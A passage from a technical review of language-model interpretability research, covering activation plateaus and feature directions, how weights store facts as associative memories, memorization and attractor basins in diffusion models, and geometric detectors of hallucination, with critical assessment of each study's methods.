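The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It held under changes to the layers, threshold, text source and measure of change, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. The effect is consistent but small. In the example above, an exponent of 2.3 raises the breaking angle of a mixture by only a degree and a half.

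The true effect could be larger if the candidates only approximate the model's real features. To check this, the researchers used a two-layer toy network with known features. It had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the exponents in the language models, and random directions gave 2.

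The check shows that the method can detect error correction. It isn't evidence that language models contain the same mechanism, because the toy network was designed to correct errors. Its neurons apply $\tanh^3$, which the language models in the study do not use. This function turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001 but an input of 1 into 0.44.

### Simpler explanations

Plateaus might be explained without superposition or any other special theory. A good language model should give similar predictions for similar texts, which produce slightly different activations. A model that reacted strongly to every small difference would often be wrong, so a good model's predictions should change little around real activations. Artificial activations are unlike anything in training, so training doesn't make the model's predictions consistent around them. If the model also reads information along particular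 directions, disturbing activations along those directions should have a larger effect, with or without superposition.

This objection is strong against the original plateau result, and Heimersheim and Mendel raised a version of it, writing that GPT-2 may simply be "weird if you go off distribution". However, the objection explains why a successful model would have plateaus, but not how the layers produce them. The cause could simply be feed-forward neurons that respond only above a threshold, which fits the evidence from GPT-2 Large. Such neurons would correct errors in a broad sense, whether or not the model uses superposition.

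The superellipse test is harder to explain this way. Correct behavior predicts flatness around real activations, but doesn't by itself predict that mixtures of two concepts will be less effective than the concepts alone. The exponents are therefore evidence that models treat certain directions differently, but they don't establish why. A model with fewer features than dimensions could also give each feature its own threshold.

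Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other possible explanations that are closer to the attractor view. Plateaus may reflect broad basins of attraction that arise from learned robustness. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers may push disturbed activations back toward it. The whole surface would then be the attractor, so a disturbance away from it would fade, but one along it would persist. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

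### Plateau boundaries as a way to find features

If features break plateaus earlier than other directions, one could look for features by testing which directions break them earliest. This would require no labeled examples, only activations from ordinary text. It could also confirm that the model uses a feature, whereas an SAE might find a feature only because it is common in the training data.

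In a promising first attempt, Heimersheim and Mendel found that a direction toward another real activation was more sensitive than nearby directions. However, they varied it toward only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space, and the later correction weakened the comparison this work relied on. Lee and Heimersheim then tested SAE features directly and found that they changed GPT-2's predictions more than completely random directions. Whether the features also had more effect than the better baseline depended on the type of SAE and how many features it used at once.

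Searching for directions with the highest superellipse exponent has not worked either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

MELBO, which looks for directions with a large effect on later layers, has been more successful. It finds directions that change a model's behavior in interpretable ways by measuring sensitivity alone, without locating any plateau boundary. Contrastive directions are simpler still, since they require only a few dozen pairs of sentences, and they had the highest average exponents in the test. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the directions for poverty and female gender together produced text about a homeless woman.

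For now, plateau boundaries are more useful for checking features than for finding them. Even checking takes a lot of compute, because each pair of directions requires many runs at different angles and mixtures. The evidence so far also only shows differences between the averages of groups of directions. To find out whether a particular direction matters, a researcher can learn more by changing it and reading what the model writes.

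## How weights store facts and training text

The disturbance experiments show how a model processes activations, but not where it stores what it learned. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer must come from the weights, because the prompt does not contain it. There are two different ways to treat weights as an associative memory. For single facts, a weight matrix can act as a lookup table that retrieves each fact in one multiplication, without an attractor. For longer passages, researchers have trained language models that repair damaged copies of their training text, and the case for basins of attraction is much stronger there.

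### A lookup table in a matrix

Suppose each fact links a key vector $k_i$, which represents a cue such as "France", to a value vector $v_i$, which represents the answer. A linear associative memory stores all the pairs in one matrix by adding up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad Wx = \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The second formula gives the matrix's output for a cue $x$. Each value appears in the output in proportion to how well its key matches the cue. This is attention without the softmax, with keys and values fixed in the weights instead of coming from the prompt. The answer is whichever of the possible values has the highest dot product with the output.

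As an example, take the keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and three values that have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The score of each value is then just the dot product of its key with the cue:

| Cue | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $(0.3, 0.95)$ | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

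The memory returns the correct value for all three keys, but the third key scores 1 for its own value and 0.8 for the second, so a little noise can close the gap. The last row is a copy of the third key turned about 19 degrees toward the second, and it returns the wrong value.

### How many facts fit

Perpendicular keys would not interfere with each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ of them. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a memory can hold far more associations if we allow slight interference between keys. With random keys and values, which are nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large, a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of associations proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every key has a different value. If many keys share values, the capacity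 may be as low as $d$.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out the exact limit. With $n$ associations, the right value scores about 1. Each wrong value gets a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2n \ln n}/d$. The right value stays ahead as long as this is less than 1, which gives

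$$d^2 > 2n \ln n$$

This argument is rough, but Barnfield and colleagues prove that the result is exact for large memories. A matrix that retrieves every association exists above the threshold but not below it. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) independently derives the same threshold from a simplified problem in which the constraints do not share their random vectors.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum of outer products works if $d^2$ exceeds $8n \ln n$, but they also construct a matrix that needs less room. The plain sum needs more because the right value's score also fluctuates, and among about $n^2$ comparisons between right and wrong values, a few have unusually large fluctuations. The better matrix stores most associations as a plain sum and reserves a small part of its dimensions for correcting the failures.

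They also consider a weaker goal, in which the right value only has to rank near the top. This could be enough inside a transformer, where later layers can refine the result. The table applies these formulas to vectors with 768 entries, the size in the smallest GPT-2:

| Requirement | Associations |
|---|---|
| No interference (perpendicular keys) | 768 |
| Every answer ranks first, plain sum | 8,200 |
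| Every answer ranks first, best matrix | 28,700 |
| Nearly every answer ranks in the top 1% | 72,800 |

The last three figures are approximate because the formulas hold for very large memories. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction for finite sizes that would raise 28,700 to about 41,600.

By comparison, a classical Hopfield network with 768 units holds only about 106 random patterns. But it has to reproduce all 768 values of a pattern, while the lookup only has to choose the right item from a fixed list of 28,700, which takes about 15 bits. The best matrix holds about 0.72 bits of information per weight and the Hopfield network about 0.14, so most of the increase in the number of items stored comes from the items being smaller.

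### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) popularized the idea that transformers contain such lookups. Geva and colleagues interpret each row of the layer's first matrix as a key and the matching column of its second matrix as that key's value. The hidden unit between them is a memory cell, whose activity determines how much of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. They conjecture that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The main difference from earlier neural memories is that the layer has no softmax, so one cell can become more active without making the others less active.

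A feed-forward layer is typically four times as wide as the token vector, so the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 cells per layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports reading these cells directly, as its title indicates. Reading the cells directly would be simpler than training a separate autoencoder, and it doesn't depend on any claim about energy or attractors.

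However, the cells probably do not correspond to facts one to one. Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units can store a number of associations proportional to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. For a GPT-2 layer, $md$ is about 2.4 million, so even allowing generously for those factors, the layer could hold many more facts than it has cells. Each fact would then be spread over many cells, and each cell would contribute to many facts.

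The proof uses a feed-forward layer to raise the match between cue and key to a power, much as dense associative memories do. A fifth power would reduce the unwanted score of 0.8 in the earlier example to 0.33 and leave the right score at 1. But the power used in the proof is about $\log_d m$, which is only 1.2 for a GPT-2 layer, so the proof doesn't suggest that ordinary layers sharpen matches this strongly.

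Most facts depend on a subject and a relation together, which is another reason to have a nonlinear layer. A linear memory given the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital" returns the sum of two separate lookups. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple layer that can respond to the combination. It has hidden units for each pair of a subject and a possible answer, and each unit squares its input. The unit for France and Paris matches both parts of the cue, so it adds $2^2 = 4$ to the score of "Paris". Units that match only one part add 1 each, and no other answer scores more than 2.

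This layer is far larger than necessary, but it let Huang and colleagues separate storing facts from using them. They froze the layer and trained attention to infer a relation from examples in the prompt, such as names paired with birthplaces, and apply it to a new name. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The same attention pattern appeared when the feed-forward layer had learned its facts through training.

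### What this predicts about real models

The theories predict that the number of facts a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues cite experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li found a nearly proportional relationship in language models trained on synthetic facts.

They also predict that facts need not be in the feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues studied a task in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens. The team proved that a one-layer transformer can answer perfectly if it has either enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights to store all the facts. There may therefore be no single place where a model stores a fact.

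During training, a simplified version of this model goes through what Nichani and colleagues call a "hallucination" stage, in which its output depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of a country, the model would name a capital, but not necessarily the right one. A plausible wrong answer can therefore occur without any false attractor, because the model has not yet learned to use the subject in its lookup.

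The exact capacities are less likely to carry over. Real names and concepts have related vectors, and similar keys interfere more than random ones, as in the three-key example. This should lower the capacity and make confusions between similar subjects more common.

### Why a lookup has no attractor

A lookup of this kind applies the matrix once, and its output is a different item from the cue. If the output "Paris" became the next cue, the memory would return whatever it had stored under "Paris", which might be a river or nothing. In the example with three keys, the output cannot serve as a cue because keys have two entries and values have at least three. Hopfield's network can use its output as the next cue because each pattern is its own value.

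The lookup tolerates some noise. In the example, every cue between about 27 and 72 degrees returns the third value, but these cues form a basin only in the weak sense that they share an answer. The output vector still changes with every small change in the cue, and the error disappears only when the readout picks the highest score. A transformer layer usually passes on the whole vector, including the unwanted values. Later layers may suppress these values, which would fit the activation plateaus, but this would be a property of the later layers and not of the stored facts.

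### Language models that repair text

Finding stored text that behaves like an attractor requires a model that can revise what it has written, such as a uniform-state diffusion language model. During training, a program replaces some of a passage's tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and the network learns to predict the original token at every position. The noise level $t$ runs from almost 0, where nearly all tokens are intact, to 1, where nearly all are random. To generate text, the model starts with random tokens and applies the network repeatedly as the noise level falls. At each step it can change any token, including one it has already changed. The state is the whole fixed-length passage, and the repeated step is one round of denoising.

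Diffusion language models have a training objective close to the one that produces basins without an energy function in small networks. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for basins in these models in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*. They trained 162 models on different fractions of a standard dataset of about a billion words, from 0.01% to all of it. The models had three sizes, about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters according to Pham's thesis, and each handled passages of 128 tokens.

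For each model, they took 5,000 passages from its training set and 5,000 from outside it. They replaced tokens in each passage, had the model restore the text, and counted how many of the replaced tokens it recovered correctly. The usual random sampling and a version that always takes the most likely token gave similar results.

A model trained on very little text restored its training passages perfectly but failed on unseen ones, often changing even the tokens that were intact. With more training data, recovery of the training passages fell and recovery of the unseen ones rose, until the two rates were the same. Pham and colleagues conclude that the basins around training text shrink while basins around unseen text grow. Larger models needed more data before this shift happened, perhaps because they can memorize more.

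The recovery rate depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a program replaces 26 of 128 tokens and the model restores half of them without changing anything else. The rate is 50% if only the replaced tokens are counted, but 90% if all tokens are. Pham and colleagues count all tokens in the experiment where the model always outputs the most likely token, and only the replaced tokens in the one with random sampling.

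The evidence for attractors is strong in the models trained on little data. The state and the repeated step are clear, and copies of a training passage damaged in different ways return to exactly the same text. The evidence is much weaker for unseen passages. A model trained on enough data usually changes some of the wording, and the result is still a sensible sentence. Pham and colleagues suggest that these attractors are flat, so that the text can move between different ways of saying the same thing. This is possible, but a model that only fills gaps with plausible words would behave in much the same way. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the new versions keep the original meaning, which Pham and colleagues leave to future work.

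### Entropy as a cheap diagnostic

The recovery test requires the original text and many rounds of denoising. Pham and colleagues also tried a measure that needs only the model's own predictions. For a token with predicted probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the conditional entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of a next-token prediction is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two tokens, and 2.3 if it splits it equally among ten. The entropy of the passage is the sum of these values over all its tokens.

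Entropy was close to zero for tokens the models recovered and higher for tokens they failed to recover. The entropy of whole passages indicated where a model was in the transition. With very little training data, the entropies of training passages and generated text both clustered near zero. At intermediate amounts of data the two distributions separated, and with the full dataset they overlapped again at values above zero.

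Pham and colleagues compared these results with perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2 Large, predicts the generated text. Perplexity was low when the models copied their training data, rose as they copied less, and fell again once they could write new text. This roughly matched the changes in recovery and entropy. Perplexity alone would be a poor test for memorization because both copied text and good new text can have low perplexity.

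The link between entropy and basin shape is still partly a guess. For continuous states, a steeper basin means lower entropy. For example, an approximately bell-shaped distribution in one dimension loses 0.69 nats of entropy when the curvature of its energy quadruples. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such formula for text.

Entropy is useful because computing it takes a single pass through the model and no search of the training data. But it is a standard measure of the model's confidence and doesn't depend on the attractor theory. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a model memorized a passage. When the models trained on all the data wrote new text, many tokens still had very low entropy. Pham and colleagues think these are mostly predictable function words, fixed grammar and common idioms.

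### Spurious states in image models

Physicists call the false minima of a Hopfield network spurious states. Pham's thesis looks for such states in diffusion models that generate images, and argues that they are the first sign that a model is producing something new.

The argument starts from an ideal model that has learned its training images $x_1, \dots, x_K$ perfectly. If the noise has variance $s^2$, its energy is

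$$E(x) = -2s^2 \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\|x - x_k\|^2 / (2s^2)}$$

This has nearly the same form as the energy of a dense associative memory, with the training images as stored patterns and the noise variance as temperature. With only two images, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, the energy has a single minimum at 0 if $s$ is larger than 1, and this minimum is neither image. If $s$ is smaller than 1, the energy has two minima, which approach the images as the noise disappears.

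This explains how blends can arise, but generation ends at very low noise, where the ideal model would almost always return a training image. If a real model ends at a blend, its network must have failed to learn the ideal energy exactly. The formula therefore gives reason to think that spurious states might appear, but only experiments can show whether they do.

Pham trained image models on 38 training-set sizes for each of four datasets, which contained handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and churches. Each model generated four times as many images as it had been trained on. Pham then sorted the results by their nearest neighbors:

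| Type | Nearly matches a training image | Nearly matches another generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Yes | Usually |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalized | No | No |

The reasoning is that a model is unlikely to produce the same new image twice by chance, so a repeated image that is absent from the training data probably has its own basin. For example, the model generated a shirt with a single sleeve several times, although the training set contained shirts with two sleeves or none.

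Spurious images were most common when the models were changing from copying to generalizing. For the church photographs, for example, their share peaked at about 4,900 training images. A toy model trained on points from a circle showed the same sequence more clearly. With two training points, it stored each in its own valley. With nine, new valleys appeared that matched none of the training points, and with 1,000 the valleys merged into a ring.

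Pham measured the basins by adding noise to each generated image and finding how much the model could remove and still return to the same image. Memorized images generally had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, and generalized images had almost none. This supports the attractor interpretation, but the test is not fully independent of the definition, because Pham identified spurious images partly by their repeated appearance, and images with large basins are more likely to appear repeatedly.

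The energy around memorized and spurious images also tended to be more sharply curved, but for the small photographs of objects the three types overlapped heavily. Pham also examined a few handpicked cases from Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator. Some prompts led to nearly the same picture from four different starting points, but that picture differed from the training image in details such as the color of the curtains. These pictures may be spurious states, but there are too few examples to say how common they are.

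The order in which spurious states and generalization appear is better established than a causal link between them, and Pham does not claim that spurious states cause generalization. The language experiments measured recovery and entropy but did not count repeated outputs, so they do not show whether text models have spurious states. One could test this by looking for passages that a model generates repeatedly but that do not occur in its training data.

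### Can the recovery test detect memorization?

A sensible test for a whole model is to compare how well it restores training passages and unseen ones. Both contain predictable words, so if the model restores the training passages much better, it must have learned something specific to them.

It is harder to draw conclusions about a single passage. If someone damages the phrase "once upon a time", almost any language model can repair it, whether or not the whole passage was in its training data. Pham and colleagues likewise write that high recovery could be explained "just by a correct conditional prediction". Drawing a conclusion would require comparing the result with that of a similar model that had never seen the passage.

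A model can restore training passages and unseen passages about equally well on average and still have memorized some of the training text. Suppose it restores 60% of the replaced tokens in most passages, but has memorized 1% of its training passages and restores those completely. This raises the training average by only 0.4 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook, even though those few passages are the ones that matter for privacy or copyright.

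The test also doesn't measure how likely a model is to produce a memorized passage by itself, because it starts near the passage, and a basin can be deep but hard to reach from random tokens. Checking whether a model leaks its training text still requires generating text and comparing it with the training data. The recovery test is more useful for measuring how robustly a model has stored a passage it is already suspected of memorizing.

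### Models that write from left to right

Pham did not test any model that generates text from left to right. Such models can memorize, and Pham cites earlier work in which researchers prompted large language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word. But this doesn't show that the passages have basins in the sense of the diffusion experiments, because these models never revise a token.

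Entropy is the easiest measure to carry over to a left-to-right model, which also gives a probability for every possible next token. One can look for long passages where entropy is unusually low. Random sampling will reproduce a long passage reliably only if the probability of each correct token is very high. If each has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces 100 tokens in a row about 37% of the time. At 0.9, the chance is less than 1 in 30,000.

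The relationship between model size and data may also carry over, since a larger model has more room to memorize. But in the experiments, the models that memorized everything were trained on only a tiny part of the dataset. A commercial model may have been trained on some passages hundreds of times and others once, so it could memorize a few and generalize on the rest. Pham expects such a mixture, with sharp basins around some passages and flat ones elsewhere, but the averages over thousands of passages do not show it.

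The recovery test would need a different design, in which one lets a model recite a memorized passage, replaces a token halfway through, and lets it continue. If the model soon returns to the original wording for many different replacements, the passage attracts nearby text, even though the wrong token remains in place. If one wrong token is usually enough to end the recitation, the model has stored a sequence of next-token predictions that works only while the preceding text matches the passage. The control would be the same test on equally predictable passages that the model had never seen.

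## Explaining wrong answers by missing or competing basins

Language models often hallucinate, giving false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones. The attractor view suggests an explanation. If each learned fact has a basin of attraction, a question about that fact leads the activation into the basin, and the model recalls the answer. A question about something the model never learned has no matching basin, so the activation ends up elsewhere and the model answers anyway. If the prompt contradicts a learned fact, the prompt and the fact's basin pull the activation toward different answers.

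Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete propose this theory in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (2026) and test it mainly on invented facts. They describe the repeated step both as moving from one layer to the next and as generating the next token. Their main measurements use only the activation from which the model predicts the first character of its answer, so they don't track change across layers or tokens.

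### Teaching a model 1,600 invented facts

Because it is hard to know what a model has learned from ordinary text, Liang and colleagues made up 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using LoRA, which freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. They applied LoRA to the query and key matrices, the value matrices, the feed-forward layers, or all of these at once.

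They also varied the training text. One version always asked for a code in the same words, while the other used 53 wordings along with paraphrases and irrelevant opening sentences. They then tested whether the model could recall the stored codes and whether it could still read a code that appeared in the prompt:

| Trained part | Stored codes, one wording | Codes in prompt, one wording | Stored codes, many wordings | Codes in prompt, many wordings |
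|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 100% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 100% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

After training on one wording, the model recalled none of the stored codes when the question was rephrased. Training on many wordings fixed this for the feed-forward layers, but codes in the prompt then had no effect on the model's answers. In the attractor explanation, changing the feed-forward layers creates deep basins that override what attention reads from the context. This fits the view of these layers as memories.

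A simpler explanation for the trade-off is that the training text contained no examples of reading a code from the prompt, so nothing in training preserved that ability. The feed-forward additions also contain far more trainable parameters than the others, because they cover three large matrices. Adding examples with a code in the prompt to the training text would help separate the two explanations. If the model then learned to do both, the trade-off would come from the training text rather than the depth of the basins.

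The researchers also tested prompts containing a code that conflicted with the stored one. After training on one wording, the model never produced the stored code. With additions in the feed-forward layers, it gave the prompt's code in 59% of cases and matched neither code in the rest. After training on many wordings, about 77% of first digits matched the stored code, but matches fell close to chance by the fifth digit. The entropy of the predictions stayed flat, so the model's confidence did not help detect these failures.

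Liang and colleagues interpret this as interference between two pulls, but some details do not fit. In their sample outputs, the model with feed-forward additions copied four digits from the prompt and got the fifth wrong, writing a 9 in four of five cases. The stored codes are random, so a pull toward each entity's own code would rarely favor the same digit. The two pulls should also not compete when the prompt and the stored code agree. In that case, reading from the prompt improved from 39% to 63% with feed-forward additions but fell from 92% to 53% with additions to the value matrices.

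### What the Jacobians show

If these components have different roles, those roles should be visible before fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues looked for them in the Jacobians of the original model, at seven layers and for five prompts. They split each Jacobian $J$ into a symmetric part $S = (J + J^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $A = (J - J^\top)/2$. The Jacobian of a downhill step on an energy landscape would have only $S$, while $A$ describes rotation. They measured symmetry by the correlation between each entry $J_{ij}$ and its mirror image $J_{ji}$, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

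The path through the value and output matrices scored 0.59 on average and 0.72 at layer 15. The path through the queries and keys scored about zero. The squared entries of the feed-forward layers' symmetric part added up to 25 times as much as those of the other components.

The product of the value and output matrices has a symmetry score of only 0.02, so the symmetry in attention does not come from the weights alone. In the middle layers, most heads direct nearly all of their attention to the first token, so only a few pass on much of the current token's own vector. These few happen to have fairly symmetric matrices. Weighting each head by its attention to the current token raises the score at layer 15 to 0.64. Models from five families had a similar peak in the middle layers, although it was lower in larger models.

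So some attention heads do behave locally like a step along the slope of an energy function, but the step could lead toward a minimum or away from one. Replacing $J$ with $-J$ can turn attraction into repulsion without changing the symmetry score or the size of $S$. For example, if a layer adds an update whose Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −0.5, a small difference along the corresponding eigenvector is halved, while an eigenvalue of +0.5 makes it grow by half. The large symmetric part of the feed-forward layers is therefore not evidence that they form basins.

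### Distance to the nearest known fact

To detect hallucinations, Liang and colleagues propose the geometric margin, the distance from an activation to the nearest average activation of a known fact. For each entity $i$, they average the final-layer activations for several wordings of its question to get a center $m_i$. The margin of a new question with activation $h$ is then

$$\delta = \min_i \|h - m_i\|$$

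A small margin should mean that the model has learned the answer. The margin is compared with the entropy of the predicted first digit, which should be high when the prediction is uncertain.

The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. Suppose three right answers have margins of 20, 30 and 90, and two wrong answers have margins of 80 and 120. The right answer has the smaller margin in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can still reject right answers. Catching both wrong answers here means rejecting every answer with a margin of 80 or more,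 including the right answer with a margin of 90.

The main test used 450 questions about the invented entities:

| Question | Number | Right answers | Mean entropy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code, training wording | 200 | 100% | 0.00 | 22 |
| Learned code, other wording | 50 | 100% | 0.00 | 35 |
| Prompt contradicts the learned code | 50 | 32% | 0.11 | 102 |
| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 0.38 | 133 |
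| Unknown entity, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.49 | 150 |

The margin had an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy 0.968. The difference was larger in practice, because about 13% of the made-up codes for unknown entities had almost no entropy. To catch all of them, an entropy threshold would have to reject 99.5% of the right answers, whereas a margin threshold would reject none.

When the stored code and the prompt conflicted, every measure taken at the first digit had an AUROC below 0.75. The nearest center belonged to the entity in question in 96% of these cases. The margin therefore indicates that the model has learned the entity, but not whether its answer will follow the stored code or the prompt.

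The result for unknown entities is less impressive than it looks. Only the known entities in the test have centers, each made from that entity's own question. Checking whether an entity's number is below 1,600 would separate the two groups just as well, without any information from inside the model.

However, a model can recall facts perfectly without forming the tight clusters that the theory treats as basins. After training on one wording, the model with feed-forward additions could recall all 1,600 codes, but the margin's AUROC was only 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. The result also shows that training can change what the margin measures.

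### How the factual test chose its centers

Liang and colleagues also tested facts that the model learned in its original training. Without any fine-tuning, they asked it 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622.

According to an appendix, they built one center for each of the 149 questions that the model had answered correctly and none for the other 47. They then measured the margins of the same 196 questions, so the detector already contained the information it was supposed to predict. As long as rewording a question moves the activation less than asking about a different country, every correctly answered question will be close to its own center. Centers built for 149 randomly chosen questions should separate those questions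 from the other 47 about as well.

The test on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, has the same flaw. The model answered only 59 correctly, and the centers came from those 59. The margin reached 0.858 and entropy 0.656.

The fairer tests apply centers from one subject to questions from another. With centers for capitals only, the margin had an AUROC of 0.171 on questions about languages, 0.528 on continents and 0.476 on TruthfulQA. It reached 0.849 on languages and continents pooled together. Since it did badly within each subject, the pooled score must come from comparing questions about languages with questions about continents.

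Better evidence of a general signal comes from a small network trained on the activations for capitals to predict the margin. It reached 0.887 on the pooled languages and continents, compared with 0.670 for entropy. But a similar network trained directly on right and wrong answers reached 0.827. Both networks are probes, and their success can be explained without basins.

The margin is therefore little more than distance to a known example. Computing it requires a center for every fact the model knows, and a known fact missing from the list of centers can look like a hallucination. Anyone with a complete list could look up the question in it instead of computing the margin.

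### Did the activations return to a basin?

Liang and colleagues came closest to testing for a return by adding random noise to the model's input vectors while it produced each digit. After training on many wordings, the model made no errors when the noise in each entry had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the vector's length, but it failed about 6% of the time at 1% and nearly 100% of the time at 2%. After training on one wording, it failed 91% of the time at 1%.

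These percentages understate the disturbance. Each vector has 2,048 entries, so the noise vector is about $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ times as long as the noise in a typical entry. Noise listed as 1% is therefore about 45% of the vector's length, so the stored codes are quite robust. But the experiment recorded only the answers and their entropy, so, as with activation plateaus, we don't know whether the activation itself returned.

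The evidence is mixed on whether paths for unknown entities end in the wrong basin. The researchers plotted the activations for 60 unknown entities with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions but distorts distances. In 31 cases, the path seemed to end in the basin of a learned entity, and these answers had lower entropy. This would mean that about half of the hallucinations come from entering the wrong basin rather than from having no basin to enter. However, measurements in the full space showed signs of this in only 9 of 100 cases. Even in those cases, the activations were about 120 from the nearest center, compared with 22 for known facts.

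For conflicts, they compared each activation with two reference runs, one that followed the stored code and one that followed the prompt. After training on many wordings, the activation stayed closer to the stored-code run at every layer and digit, even though the output no longer matched that code. However, the additions to the weights were on in the conflict run and off in the run that followed the prompt, so the distances may mostly reflect this difference rather than a pull toward a memory.

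### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues have a stronger argument for looking inside the model, which is that larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are confident. On a set of general-knowledge questions, wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1 made up 0.3% of all errors in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 20% in one with 14 billion.

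A short calculation explains the trend. Entropy falls below 0.1 when the highest logit leads the second by about 5. Among wrong answers, this lead has a roughly exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, so the share of confident errors is about

$$C = e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$$

where $c$ is the lead needed for low entropy. The largest Qwen model in the test had $c = 4.75$ and $\bar\Delta = 3.01$. The formula gives 21%, close to what the researchers observed. It uses only the model's outputs and would hold whether or not facts have basins.

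Entropy by definition cannot help much with these errors, and its AUROC on them was 0.54. Ordinary linear probes reached 0.75, so the activations contain some information that the output lacks. The claim that the margin improves with scale rests on experiments that varied the width of a toy network.

### One prompt with two answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) instead treats a hallucination as an attractor that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave. The repeated step is generating a token, and the state is the activation at each step.

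The experiment began with 61 prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. The model completed each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a program searched the text for known right and wrong answers. For 27 prompts, at least two completions contained a right answer and at least two contained a wrong one. For example, the model sometimes gave the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw, which is right, and sometimes as Yangon. Comparing completions of the same prompt is a good design because it removes differences between questions.

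Right and wrong runs had identical predictions for the first token and usually very different ones for the second. Akarlar interprets this as an early commitment to one path. But some sudden divergence is inevitable, because the same prompt always gives the same initial probabilities, and runs that sample different first tokens then have different inputs.

The main evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Akarlar patched one layer at the step after the first token and let the model continue:

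| Patch | Desired change | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right run's activation into a wrong run | Wrong to right | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Wrong run's activation into a right run | Right to wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% |

Each layer had only 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 33.3% correction rate is 18% to 53%. Sampling a new answer gave a correct one 10.4% of the time, and patching in an activation from a correct answer to a different prompt worked 12.5% of the time. The correction rate differed from resampling with $p = 0.025$ but from the unrelated patch only with $p = 0.056$. These tests do not correct for selecting the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

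The rates are noisy across repeated measurements. At layer 20, a single patch at the same step corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of wrong runs in three parts of the study, and it corrupted 87.5% or 58.3% of right runs. Patching four consecutive steps corrected 33.3% of wrong runs. Akarlar takes this as a sign that escape requires sustained effort, but 33.3% is only one more correction in 24 trials than the best single patch at that layer.

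### Base rates and words already written

The gap between 87.5% and 33.3% could reflect that there are more ways to be wrong than right. If a patch disrupts the run so much that the model in effect samples a new answer, that answer will usually be wrong, whichever activation was patched in. For the prompts in the patching experiment, only about one new answer in ten was right, so disruption alone might corrupt up to nine answers in ten, enough to produce the 87.5% corruption rate.

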